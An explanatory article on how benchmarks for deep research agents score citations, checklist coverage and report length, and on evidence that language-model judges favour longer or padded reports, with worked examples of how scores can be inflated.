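Gemini's citation accuracy also fell in the regrading, from 81% to 72%, but that explains little of the drop in its count. Dividing the count by the accuracy gives about 74 pairs per report, compared with 137 for the original results. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 divided the text into fewer claims or merged more of them. Some of the cited pages may also have changed or disappeared, and the stored reports may not be the ones Du and colleagues first graded.

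The agents rank in the same order each time, but the gaps between them change a great deal. DualGraph on GPT-5 has about 80 effective citations, which is well above Gemini's 53 under the same judge but well below Gemini's original figure of 111. Counts are therefore comparable only when one judge grades all the reports at about the same time.

In May 2026, Du and colleagues also changed the official citation judge in FACT from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.4 mini. This was part of a switch prompted by Google's plan to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged report quality. In their announcement, they compared the candidate judges for report quality with human raters, but did not do the same for the new citation judge.

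### One fact on ten pages

Shi and colleagues argue that a low count often reflects how an agent works rather than the quality of its reports. A report with eight citations can't have more than eight effective ones, however well it answers the question. The limit is slightly looser in practice, because one citation can cover a sentence with several facts. Some agents also stop searching once the underlying model decides it has enough evidence, which keeps the count low even if the evidence is sufficient.

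Agents that filter their sources also score lower. Shi and colleagues give the example of Baijiahao, a Baidu publishing platform where posts often copy material from better sites such as Zhihu. An agent that cites both the original and the copy gets one more effective citation than an agent that discards the copy, even though the extra citation adds little or nothing for the reader.

Their own agent has the highest count in their comparison, so this criticism isn't an excuse for a poor result. It shows, from how the score works, that an agent's count can be inflated. It doesn't show that any particular agent's count is inflated, because they don't measure how many of any agent's citations are duplicates or come from weak pages.

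The underlying difficulty is that FACT counts pairs, which are neither facts nor sources. Three very different reports can have the same score:

| Report | Distinct facts | Distinct pages | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, cited to ten pages | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten facts, all from one page | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten facts, each from its own page | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The merging step is meant to stop a report from getting credit for repeating a fact from the same page. It doesn't help with the first report, because it only compares claims that share a web address. If ten news sites publish the same agency story, the judge keeps all ten pairs because their addresses differ. All ten then pass, since each page supports the claim.

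An evaluator could instead merge pairs that state the same fact, which would give the first report a score of 1. But that would also remove the credit for independent confirmation, which is useful when a figure is disputed. To keep that credit, the evaluator would have to work out which pages are independent and which copy each other, and FACT doesn't collect the information needed for that.

There is some evidence that more cited statements do not necessarily mean better research. In *ReportBench* (2025), Gemini's agent wrote more than three times as many cited statements per report as OpenAI's, but found almost the same share of the papers in expert reference lists (3.6% for Gemini's and 3.3% for OpenAI's).

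### Separate amounts in DEER

One alternative is to measure facts, citations and sources separately. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, do this in a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks. One of its seven dimensions, information sufficiency, includes three amounts:

- information amount
- citation amount
- reference amount

An evaluator derives these measures from the claims and sources that pass DEER's checks. DEER also checks some claims that have no citation of their own. As their names suggest, the measures separate how much a report establishes from how many links it has and how many sources it uses. In the table above, the report with one fact on ten pages would do well on references and badly on information, while the report with ten facts from one page would do the opposite.

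The separate scores make it easier to see where an agent is weak. On the conference slides for *DEER*, evidence coverage scores 6.8 and reference amount only 4.2. Han and colleagues conclude that deep research agents tend to rely on few references. A single count could hide this, because an agent can produce many supported pairs from a few long pages.

DEER still treats more references as better. Han and colleagues regard a small set of references as a shortcoming, but Shi and colleagues point out that it can result from careful filtering. The count doesn't show which is the case, because it is the same for five excellent sources as for five convenient ones.

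A high score for information sufficiency also doesn't mean that a report does what the user asked. Of the 16 systems that Han and colleagues tested, the deep research version of Qwen3-235B scored highest for information sufficiency, with 7.90 out of 10, but its score for fulfilling the request was the fourth-lowest, at 4.13. GPT-5 with reasoning but no web search scored only 4.16 for information sufficiency, yet it tied for the highest score on fulfilling the request, 5.57. Han and colleagues suggest that adding a wide range of external material can make a report's definition of the problem and the structure of its argument less clear.

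### From counting to recall in DeepResearch Bench II

DeepResearch Bench II, which the same lab released in February 2026, drops FACT and replaces its open-ended count with information recall, a form of coverage based on articles written by experts. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the benchmark has 132 tasks and 9,430 rubric items, or about 71 per task. A program extracted the items from the articles, and people then revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review. Each item requires a fact, an inference or a point of presentation, and if it includes a number, the agent's report has to match that number explicitly.

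This removes the reward for duplicates. A required fact gets the same credit with one source as with ten, and a well-sourced fact that isn't on the list gets none. Shi and colleagues tested several agents on both benchmarks, and the results show how much the change matters:

| Agent | Effective citations (DeepResearch Bench) | Information recall (DeepResearch Bench II) |
|---|---|---|
| DualGraph, on GPT-4.1 | 76.33 | 34.21% |
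| DualGraph without its knowledge graph | 62.96 | 32.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 53.38 | 38.66% |
| WebWeaver | 48.59 | 29.58% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 21.69 | 33.06% |
| Grok | 7.28 | 32.08% |
| WebShaper | 4.43 | 21.80% |

Grok had about 7 effective citations and WebWeaver had about 49, yet Grok recalled more of the experts' facts. The citation counts and recall scores come from benchmarks with different questions, so they don't describe the same reports. Still, such a large difference is evidence against using effective citations to measure how much useful information an agent finds.

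The two versions of DualGraph give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether they use the knowledge graph. Adding the graph raised effective citations by 21% and information recall by 6% (two percentage points). Some of the extra material was probably information an expert would include, but the improvement looks much larger when measured by citation count than by recall.

Information recall gives no credit for a fact that the expert article left out, even if the fact is true, relevant and well sourced. According to the LongCat report, an item also requires only that the fact be in the agent's report, not that a citation support it, so an agent could write the fact from memory, cite nothing and still get the point. Citations affect the result only when the supporting sentence cites a blocked source article, in which case the item scores −1.

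In the LongCat report's comparison from September 2026, all four agents missed more than half of the required information. Information recall was 42% for the Gemini and ChatGPT agents, 44% for Claude's and 46% for LongCat's own.

Du and colleagues say that the two benchmarks have different purposes and that they will keep maintaining the first. They updated FACT's judge three months after releasing the second benchmark, so FACT can still count effective citations for new agents.

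## How longer reports gain points on coverage checklists

DeepResearch Bench II gives no extra credit for citing the same fact ten times, but it doesn't penalize length either. Other coverage rubrics work the same way. Evaluators fix the number of checklist items before grading, so extra text can satisfy more items without increasing the number the report is scored against. If the judge reads the report correctly, adding text either raises coverage or leaves it unchanged.

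### Where the items come from

Experts wrote the checklist items by hand for ScholarQA-CS, the benchmark that preceded ScholarQA-CS2. Asai and colleagues asked each expert to research a question for about 40 minutes, using academic search engines but no chatbots, and to list the points that a correct answer needs. The expert then spent another 20 to 50 minutes reading answers from several online services and revised the list.

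The experts sorted their items into two groups. An answer without the "most important" items would be misleading or incomplete. The "nice to have" items were helpful but "could potentially be omitted in a short answer". The nice-to-have items still earn points, at half the weight of the important ones. With five important items and four nice-to-have ones, a short answer that includes only the important items can score at most 10 out of 14, or 71%, on this part of the rubric.

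ScholarQA-CS2 uses a language model to write its checklist items. Bragg and colleagues note that the older checklists reflected the preferences of two annotators, so an agent could be tuned to match them. They instead collected reports from ten systems, including two language models without search. A language model extracted the points each report presented as necessary, labelled each one "answer critical" or "valuable", and merged overlapping points.

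Pooling reports this way may favour long ones. The model is prompted to extract as much of the relevant material in each report as possible, so a long report can contribute more items than a short one. Bragg and colleagues tested a related bias by rebuilding the rubrics without one system's reports and regrading that system. Three of the five systems they tried lost an average of 2.5 points of coverage, while the other two lost less than a point. With only four systems in the pool, the average loss was 5 points. The experiment measures the benefit of contributing to the rubric rather than the benefit of length, but the two overlap if long reports contribute the most items.

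Experts seem to prefer the pooled rubrics. When Hwang and colleagues had them compare three rubrics for the same question, the pooled version won 70% of its comparisons, against 40% for one that a language model wrote from its own knowledge and 28% for the human-written one. However, the experts' instructions defined a good rubric partly by how comprehensive it was, which may have favored rubrics that covered more.

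*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) takes its checklist items from a single human-written text. A language model extracts the essential facts from that text and checks whether the agent's report contains them. This limits the list to what one writer thought worth including, but it also leaves out anything that writer forgot.

### How a judge awards the points

The judge in ScholarQA-CS2 gives each checklist item 0, 1 or 2 points, and critical items count twice as much as valuable ones. One example in its instructions uses a question about benchmarks for medical text. A report gets 0 on the datasets item if it never mentions datasets, 1 if it mentions one without discussing it, and 2 if it names well-known datasets and gives some details. A longer report can therefore score higher by covering more items and by including the detail needed for full marks.

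In a sample rubric about bias and hallucination in AI models, one of the valuable items covers the implications for high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and it has a weight of 1/14. A good paragraph on these implications adds about 7 percentage points of coverage, or just under 2 points to the benchmark's overall average. The report gains the same number of points whether the person asking is a hospital manager or a student who wanted only the technical explanation.

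### The arithmetic of chance hits

A simple model shows why length would help even an agent that had no idea what was on the rubric. Suppose that every claim in a report has the same probability *p* of covering a given item, and that each claim hits or misses independently of the others. The probability that all *n* claims miss the item is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

Expected coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

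The second column of the table uses a probability of 0.02, and the third uses 0.04. The last column uses 0.04 for half of the items and zero for the other half, which keeps the average at 0.02.

| Claims in the report | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.04 | Half the items out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 64% | 32% |
| 50 | 64% | 87% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 98% | 49% |
| 200 | 98% | almost 100% | 50% |

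An agent whose claims are twice as likely to match a checklist item needs only half as many claims to get the same score. It reaches 87% coverage with 50 claims, while the less selective agent needs 100. The coverage score doesn't reflect this difference, although most readers would prefer the shorter report.

The returns also shrink quickly. At a probability of 0.02, the first 50 claims add 64 points of coverage, the next 50 add 23, and the next 100 add fewer than 12.

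The independence assumption is the weak part of the model, because claims in a real report come in clusters. Ten sentences about the same subtopic tend to hit the same checklist item or miss the same ones, so coverage rises more slowly than the formula predicts. A well-planned report can do better than the formula predicts, because its writer works out what the reader needs and covers each point once. As the last column shows, adding text doesn't help with items that the agent can't reach at all.

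### What happened on ResearchRubrics

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct data on length. It graded three commercial agents on 101 tasks, ranging from business planning and history to everyday consumer research. Each task has a rubric of 20 to 43 items, with 2,593 items in all. One expert drafted each task and its rubric, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. No language model wrote any of the items.

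Only 28% of the checklist items check for things the user explicitly asked for. Another 39% are implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed person would expect without asking. For an explanation of a medical treatment, these might include side effects or cost. Longer reports can gain points on implicit items because an agent that can't tell which unrequested points matter can include many of them, and some may be on the checklist. The remaining items concern how well a report combines its sources, follows instructions, communicates and uses references.

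| Agent | Average words | Rubric score | Correlation between words and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 7,519 | 67.7% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,270 | 66.4% | 0.27 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1,829 | 56.6% | 0.15 |

The longest reports scored highest and the shortest scored lowest. The last column compares each agent's long reports with its own short ones. The correlations for Gemini and OpenAI are fairly weak, though Sharma and colleagues call them moderate. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in scores associated with length, about 8% for Gemini and 7% for OpenAI. Perplexity's correlation could easily be due to chance.

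These correlations also compare reports on different questions, so they are affected by how hard each question is. Gemini averaged 72% on tasks that needed little step-by-step reasoning and 66% on those that needed the most. The correlation would understate the benefit of extra length on any one question if harder tasks also lead to longer reports, and overstate it if agents write more about questions they find easy.

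Comparing agents gives a rough check on the formula. Perplexity's reports scored 56.6% with about 1,800 words. If every further stretch of text had the same chance of covering each item, a report of Gemini's length, roughly four times as long, would have scored about 97%. Gemini scored 67.7%, only 11 points more than Perplexity. The agents differ in much more than length, and the rubric score doesn't measure only coverage, but a gap of almost 30 points between the prediction and the result suggests that agents missed many items for reasons that more text wouldn't fix. Sharma and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with unstated requirements and with combining evidence from several documents.

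Partial credit may explain some of the advantage of longer reports. A judge can mark an item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a partially satisfied item earns half of its points. When Sharma and colleagues gave no partial credit, the correlation between length and score dropped from 0.28 to 0.20 for Gemini, which would fit with longer reports mentioning more items without covering them properly. But the correlation hardly changed for OpenAI.

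Sharma and colleagues believe that the link between length and score mostly reflects "legitimate information density rather than padding". They argue mainly that each checklist item requires specific content, so text without that content shouldn't earn the points. They also concede that a language-model judge might favour long reports even when it marks one item at a time. They say that separating the two explanations would require varying a report's length while keeping its information the same. They didn't run that experiment, so they haven't shown that information density explains most of the link.

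It is reasonable for a checklist to reward reports that cover more, since a report that never mentions side effects can't easily get the point for side effects. But the score doesn't measure whether the extra words are worth reading. At 250 words a minute, an average Gemini report takes 30 minutes to read and an average Perplexity report takes a little over 7. A reader may be glad to spend the other 23 minutes on a medical decision but not on choosing a toaster, and the report gets the same score either way.

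### What negative criteria take away

Unlike a pure coverage rubric, ResearchRubrics has some items that subtract points. Every item has a weight between −5 and 5, and the judge gives it a mark *m* of 1 if it is satisfied, 0.5 if it is partially satisfied and 0 if it is not satisfied.

Score = sum of (weight × *m*) over all items ÷ sum of the positive weights

Three items from a task about whether social media has done more good than harm show how this works:

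- The report covers at least five areas of society, such as politics and mental health (+5).
- It discusses a policy or legal response to social media's effects (+3).
- It makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations (−4).

If these were the whole rubric, a report that covers five areas, omits policy and makes some blanket statements would score (5 + 0 − 2) ÷ 8, or 38%. Without the blanket statements, it would score 63%.

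Negative criteria are meant to catch common failures such as factual errors, irrelevant material and verbosity. They let added text lower a score, which can't happen when a checklist measures only coverage. But they apply only where the experts expected a problem and wrote an item for it, so they don't penalize length in general.

The penalties can also be small. The weighting guide suggests −1 for a minor tangent and +2 or +3 for an important feature of a strong answer, so a report that includes one tangent and one +3 item still gains 2 points. Serious errors carry weights of −4 or −5, so the negative criteria give an agent a stronger reason to avoid false statements than to be brief.

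### A score for length itself

The first version of ScholarQA-CS graded length directly. According to Asai and colleagues, the experts' items made up 60% of the score, and the other 40% came from general criteria applied to every question: length, expertise, citations, and excerpts from the sources. A language-model judge scored each criterion, and the final score was a weighted sum.

Asai and colleagues don't state how long an answer should be, or how the 40% is divided among the four criteria. That division determines how many points an answer can lose for being too long. Suppose each criterion is worth 10 points, and the remaining 60 are spread over five important items and four nice-to-have ones. An important item is then worth 8.6 points and a nice-to-have item 4.3. An answer that loses all 10 points for length can still score higher by adding three nice-to-have items, which are worth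 12.9 points together. Under these assumptions, the rule mainly discourages length that adds few or no new items.

The same 40% also includes points for having citations and excerpts at all. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that systems lacking either tend to score poorly even if they do well on everything else. Length is one of several general qualities in this share of the score, and the points for citations and excerpts encourage longer answers.

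According to Bragg and colleagues, Asai and colleagues themselves saw these heuristic weights as a limitation of the benchmark. ScholarQA-CS2 drops the general criteria, including length. But *SciAtlas* (2026) still uses the older scoring, reporting ScholarQA-CS results with length among the general criteria.

Evaluators can still add an explicit penalty for length. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source tool for rubric grading that offers length penalties to counter judges' bias toward long text. Someone has to decide how long is too long, though, and the right length for a report on banking regulation in six countries is too long for an answer about one drug's side effects.

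### Padding the ten-claim report

ScholarQA-CS2 uses answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question, to discourage off-topic paragraphs. The earlier report, in which seven of ten claims were fully supported, shows how well this works.

Suppose a report on recycling electric-car batteries covers 60% of the rubric, and all of its paragraphs are relevant. The agent then adds ten obvious claims, each with one source that fully supports it. The claims could be on-topic, such as that electric cars run on rechargeable batteries, or off-topic, such as that solar panels turn sunlight into electricity. Either way, they cover no new rubric items, so coverage stays at 60%. If they are off-topic, half of the report's paragraphs are now irrelevant.

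| Score | Original | With off-topic padding | With on-topic padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Citation precision, averaged by claim | 0.875 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Answer relevance | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **ScholarQA-CS2 average** | **0.79** | **0.72** | **0.85** |
| Effective citations (DeepResearch Bench) | 6 | 16 | 16 |

Recall, the share of claims with full support, rises from 7/10 to 17/20. Precision, which leaves out the two uncited claims, rises from 7/8 to 17/18. Claims 8, 9 and 10 are as badly sourced as before, but they make up a smaller share of the report.

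Off-topic and on-topic padding each raise the number of effective citations by ten, because DeepResearch Bench's citation check doesn't compare claims with the question. The report's ScholarQA-CS2 average, however, falls 7 points with off-topic padding and rises more than 5 with on-topic padding.

If the agent found proper sources for claims 8, 9 and 10, recall and precision would both be 1 and the average would be 0.90. Adding ten obvious sentences achieves about half of that improvement without fixing any of those claims. Adding a hundred would bring the average to 0.89 and make the report eleven times as long as the original.

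The actual gain could be larger or smaller. The judge skips introductory sentences, so some of the most obvious padding might not count towards recall or precision, but on-topic padding might cover a rubric item by chance. If each added claim had a 0.02 chance of covering any given missing item, ten of them would be expected to raise coverage from 0.60 to 0.67 and the average to 0.87.

### What answer relevance catches and misses

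Hwang and colleagues added answer relevance because, when they first read reports from deep research systems, they found that the systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up. The other three scores would not penalize this, because an off-topic paragraph about solar panels can be accurate and well cited without lowering the coverage score.

The judge's instructions define relevance fairly broadly. In one example, for a question about the conditions of horses in South Africa, a paragraph on general animal welfare in the country is potentially relevant, but one on pig welfare isn't. Useful background and any paragraph that gives context for another part of the answer also count as relevant.

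Those allowances are sensible because a good report often needs background, but they also let on-topic padding pass. For example, a paragraph explaining what a battery is counts as context in a report on battery recycling, even if the person who asked is a chemical engineer. Repetition can pass too, because the judge evaluates whether a paragraph addresses the question and isn't instructed to check whether an earlier one already made the same point.

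Because the score counts paragraphs, it depends on how the agent arranges its text. The judge has to list entire paragraphs as irrelevant, so a stray sentence inside a useful paragraph will probably go unpenalized. A report with eight relevant paragraphs and two irrelevant ones scores 0.80. Merging the two irrelevant paragraphs into one raises the score to 8/9, or 0.89, without removing a word. Adding ten paragraphs of on-topic background instead raises it to 18/20, or 0.90, so on-topic padding can partly offset the penalty for irrelevant paragraphs.

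Because of the same weakness, even off-topic padding can raise the overall average. In the battery example, the padding adds 0.15 to recall and 0.07 to precision, so the average rises as long as answer relevance falls by less than 0.22. If the agent fits its ten claims about solar panels into two paragraphs of a ten-paragraph report, relevance falls only to 0.80 and the average rises from 0.79 to 0.80.

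An evaluator could weight relevance by words instead of paragraphs, which would remove the benefit of merging paragraphs. On-topic text that the reader doesn't need is a harder problem, because a judge can't recognize it without knowing what the reader already knows. Even judging relevance is difficult, and of the four ScholarQA-CS2 scores, answer relevance matched experts' overall preferences least well.

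## Whether language-model judges favour length itself

A language-model judge may prefer a longer report because it contains more of what the reader needs, or because it looks more thorough. Only the second is length bias, a preference for longer text when its content is no better. The link that Sharma and colleagues found between length and rubric scores could have either cause.

Experiments that lengthen a text without adding content show that some judges favour padding. But most of these experiments use short answers. There is less evidence on full reports, and it is partly contradictory.

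### Desirability and information mass

Much of the research on length bias concerns the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits the win rate into two components.

- Desirability doesn't depend on length. It covers qualities that make an answer trustworthy, such as being correct, consistent and free of toxic content.
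- Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on its length.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of overlong chatbot answers, describes controlled experiments in which length affected win rates by changing an answer's information mass. This was measured with conditional entropy, which is how unpredictable a text is given its context. A sentence that repeats the previous one is easy to predict, so it adds almost no information mass compared with a sentence that states a new fact.

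On this account, a judge that prefers a longer answer may be responding to real content. But an unexpected sentence about solar panels would add information mass to a report on battery recycling even though the reader has no use for it. The split can therefore separate new material from repetition without showing whether the new material is useful.

### Adding filler and cutting answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on two sets of short answers. For 50 pairs, a language model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a comprehensive answer to about 40% of its length, always at the end of a sentence.

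A judge that scores only content should call the filler pairs a tie, or slightly prefer the shorter answer, and should prefer the full answer to the cut one. A judge that scores only length would choose the longer answer in every pair. The filler pairs therefore test for length bias, and the cut pairs check that a judge can detect missing content.

The score for the filler pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no overall preference.

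| Judge | Preference for the answer with filler | Chose the full answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | at least 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

All five judges usually noticed missing content, but three also favoured filler. With 50 pairs, Llama's +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs and could be chance, so the evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is much weaker than the evidence that Llama prefers longer ones.

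Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the filler, and two of the three judges that favoured it are Gemini models. Their preference may partly reflect a bias towards their own model family's style, although that wouldn't explain Llama's result. Elaboration can also make an answer easier to follow, so preferring it isn't always a mistake.

Soumik found that formatting influenced the judges more than length did. When two answers had the same content but only one used headings, lists and similar formatting, all five judges favoured the formatted one, with scores from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of 30 such pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this preference for some of them, but none of the methods Soumik tried reliably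 reduced the preference for length.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, got a more reassuring result. They tested 21 judges, some released as recently as early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 human-judged comparisons between chatbot answers. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers, and every correlation was below 0.011.

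All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.003, yet both clearly favoured filler in Soumik's test, possibly because ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length. If longer answers are often worse in other ways, their lower quality can offset a judge's preference for length, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the judge ignores padding. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising, because they used a single set of instructions for comparing answers.

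### Padding whole reports

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, ran a similar test on long reports. They sampled 300 reports that language models had written from web sources, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter the presentation without changing the logic. Two annotators checked the altered reports. There were five kinds of alteration:

- making the report longer by restating points in other words
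- adding headings, numbering and short transitions
- strengthening hedges and general cautions
- labelling existing statements as "evidence"
- spelling out existing causal links step by step

Judges including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 then compared each altered report with its original on eight aspects of logical quality. Adding length was the most consistently effective way to win a judge's preference, and stronger hedging was the least effective.

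The size of the effect is less clear because Zhao and colleagues chart the success rates without giving figures in the text. They also count only how often a judge chose the altered report. A judge that guessed would also choose it fairly often, so the differences between the five alterations are more informative than any single rate.

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, LogicJudge, to focus on logic. It agreed with human experts on 73% to 75% of pairs, more than any of the 17 models they compared it with, but it was still swayed by length. They suggest that restating a point can make its support easier to trace, in which case some human readers might also benefit from the longer version.

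A test with a different grading method found no clear reward for padding. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade financial research reports against yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether a report compares a company with named competitors. They lengthened 30 reports by 40%, either by adding irrelevant passages from another field of research or by duplicating paragraphs. Two judges then graded the padded reports on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the change in score from a regrade of the unpadded reports, with 95% intervals in brackets.

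| Added text | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

The judges did penalise missing content. When Wang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered one of the rubric's questions, both judges' scores for that question fell by about two thirds.

Still, 30 reports are too few to rule out a reward for padding of up to about 3 points. Among the agents' ordinary reports, DeepSeek gave about 3.1 more points to reports that were 40% longer, so the test could have missed a padding effect close to that size. The added text was also easy to recognise as useless. Wang and colleagues didn't test on-topic filler, which an agent is more likely to write.

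The two experiments differ in grading and padding. In *ReportLogic*, judges compared two reports, and the padding restated points in new words. In *RubricAtlas*, judges checked one report against a list of checkpoints, and the padding was irrelevant or copied. Checkpoints may well protect against length bias, but these results can't separate their effect from that of the cruder padding.

### How well judges handle reports

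Testing judges on short answers may reveal little about how they assess reports. The answers in MT-Bench average 194 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on texts that average about 9,250 tokens, including deep research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing.

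Eight judges each chose between two texts, with and without a rubric and with and without a reference text. Across all 32 combinations, they matched the experts' verdicts only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination reached 67%.

Giving the judges a rubric raised their agreement with experts from 55% to 71% on plain-text deep research reports from DeepResearch Bench, and from 41% to 48% on a newer set of 640 formatted documents. Agreement below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judges did worse than guessing, because they got no credit for giving two reports the same score when the experts preferred one.

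Agreement with the experts generally fell as texts got longer in three of the six datasets, including the newer set of deep research reports. On the DeepResearch Bench reports, agreement was highest for the second-shortest quarter. Longer texts are often harder to judge, but lower agreement doesn't show whether the mistakes favour long reports.

In one example, Qwen3-Max overrated a long report, giving it 9.26 when the human score was 5.87. The user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, but most of it covered simulation software in general, and only a few sentences dealt with orientation. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges can mistake "surface richness" for a real answer. They chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

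Other evaluations of deep research reports found no general reward for length. Han and colleagues compared word counts with quality scores for 800 reports in *DEER* and found almost no correlation, either overall or within most of the 50 tasks. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Gemini's reports were the longest, averaging over 9,000 tokens, and had the lowest overall quality score despite doing well on individual qualities. The researchers suspect that the judge may penalise very long texts. Neither study held content constant, a weakness shared by the MT-Bench correlations, but both provide evidence that not every judge rewards length.

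### The RACE score and its reference reports

DeepResearch Bench scores the quality of each report by comparing it with a reference report, using a method called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). Du and colleagues describe it as follows.

1. The judge decides how much weight the task should give to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. RACE averages the weights over several trials.
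2. The judge writes detailed criteria for each of these dimensions and weights those too.
3. It reads the agent's report and the reference report together, and scores both on every criterion.
4. The weighted scores give a total for the agent's report, *T*, and one for the reference, *R*.

RACE score = 100 × *T* ÷ (*T* + *R*)

The formula compresses differences between reports. If the reference gets 8 points, a report with 6 points scores 43 and one with 10 scores 56. Perplexity's average of 42.25, where 50 would match the reference, corresponds to only about 73% of the reference's points.

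Du and colleagues added the reference because judges gave almost every report a high score when they graded it alone. The reference also raised RACE's agreement with experts from 66.6% to 71.3% of pairs in a test on 50 Chinese tasks.

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* still used the Gemini reference reports in September 2026, though they date from around April 2025. These references are probably long, since Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words on ResearchRubrics. If so, they may favour agents that also write long reports.

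The RACE formula itself doesn't favour length. For a given reference score, a report that earns more points always gets a higher RACE score, however long it is. The judge also writes the criteria from the task, so the extra topics in a long reference don't automatically become requirements. Any effect of length would have to arise in step 3. Next to a 7,500-word reference, an 1,800-word report may look thin and lose points for comprehensiveness, but it might also look more readable and gain points for readability.

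There appears to be no published test of this. An evaluator could run one by grading the same reports against the current references and then against condensed versions with the same content. If short reports scored higher against the condensed versions, the length of the reference would be affecting the scores. A judge's agreement with experts can't settle the question, because the experts might share the same preference.

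RACE has no correction for length, so any bias would also carry over to benchmarks that reuse the method, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026).

### Correcting scores with a regression

The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which researchers developed in 2024 for the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval. They fit a statistical model of the judge's verdicts that includes length, then remove the length term. A simplified version is:

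log-odds of winning = *q* + *b* × *d*

Here *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *b* is how strongly length is associated with winning, and *q* is the advantage that remains when the lengths are equal. Setting *d* to zero gives the corrected win rate. Suppose a system wins 70% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85, and the length term accounts for 0.65 of that. The remaining 0.20 gives a corrected win rate of 55%.

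This method is cheap because it needs no new answers or verdicts. It also made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate with long answers and brought its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*

But *b* captures everything that goes with length, including content. Suppose a perfectly fair judge gives one point for each useful fact, and every report uses 100 words per fact.

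| Report | Words | Useful facts | Score | Score adjusted to 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

In a regression, each 100 words would add one point to the score. Adjusting both reports' scores to a length of 1,000 words would then make them equal, even though B has twice as many useful facts. A biased judge that gave one point per 100 words, regardless of content, would produce the same scores. Scores and word counts alone therefore can't show whether the adjustment removes bias or credit for real content.

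In the *RubricAtlas* data, agents that read more web pages also wrote longer reports, with a correlation of 0.44 within tasks. With DeepSeek as the judge, reading about 2.7 times as many pages was associated with a score 1.2 points higher. When Wang and colleagues added report length to the regression, the difference shrank to 1.0 points. That change is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction one would expect if part of the benefit of research comes from having more to report.

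### Matching lengths, word limits and checkpoints

Evaluators can instead compare only texts of similar length. AdapAlpaca, by Hu and colleagues, compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. This avoids assuming a formula for the effect of length, but it requires references in every range. With three ranges, DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 tasks, would need 300 reference reports instead of 100.

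Matching agents' existing reports by length is cheaper, but it discards reports without a close match. On ResearchRubrics, where Gemini's reports were about four times as long as Perplexity's, the few matches would mostly pair unusually short Gemini reports with unusually long Perplexity ones, which may not represent either agent well. Matching can also hide differences in content, because an agent that normally finds and reports more gets no credit for it.

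When agents have close scores, the choice of length correction can also decide which one ranks first. In *RubricAtlas*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first under both judges, and it stayed first after Wang and colleagues adjusted for length with a regression. In length-matched comparisons, however, it won 52% of the time and GLM-5.3 won 60%. Claude's original lead was only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

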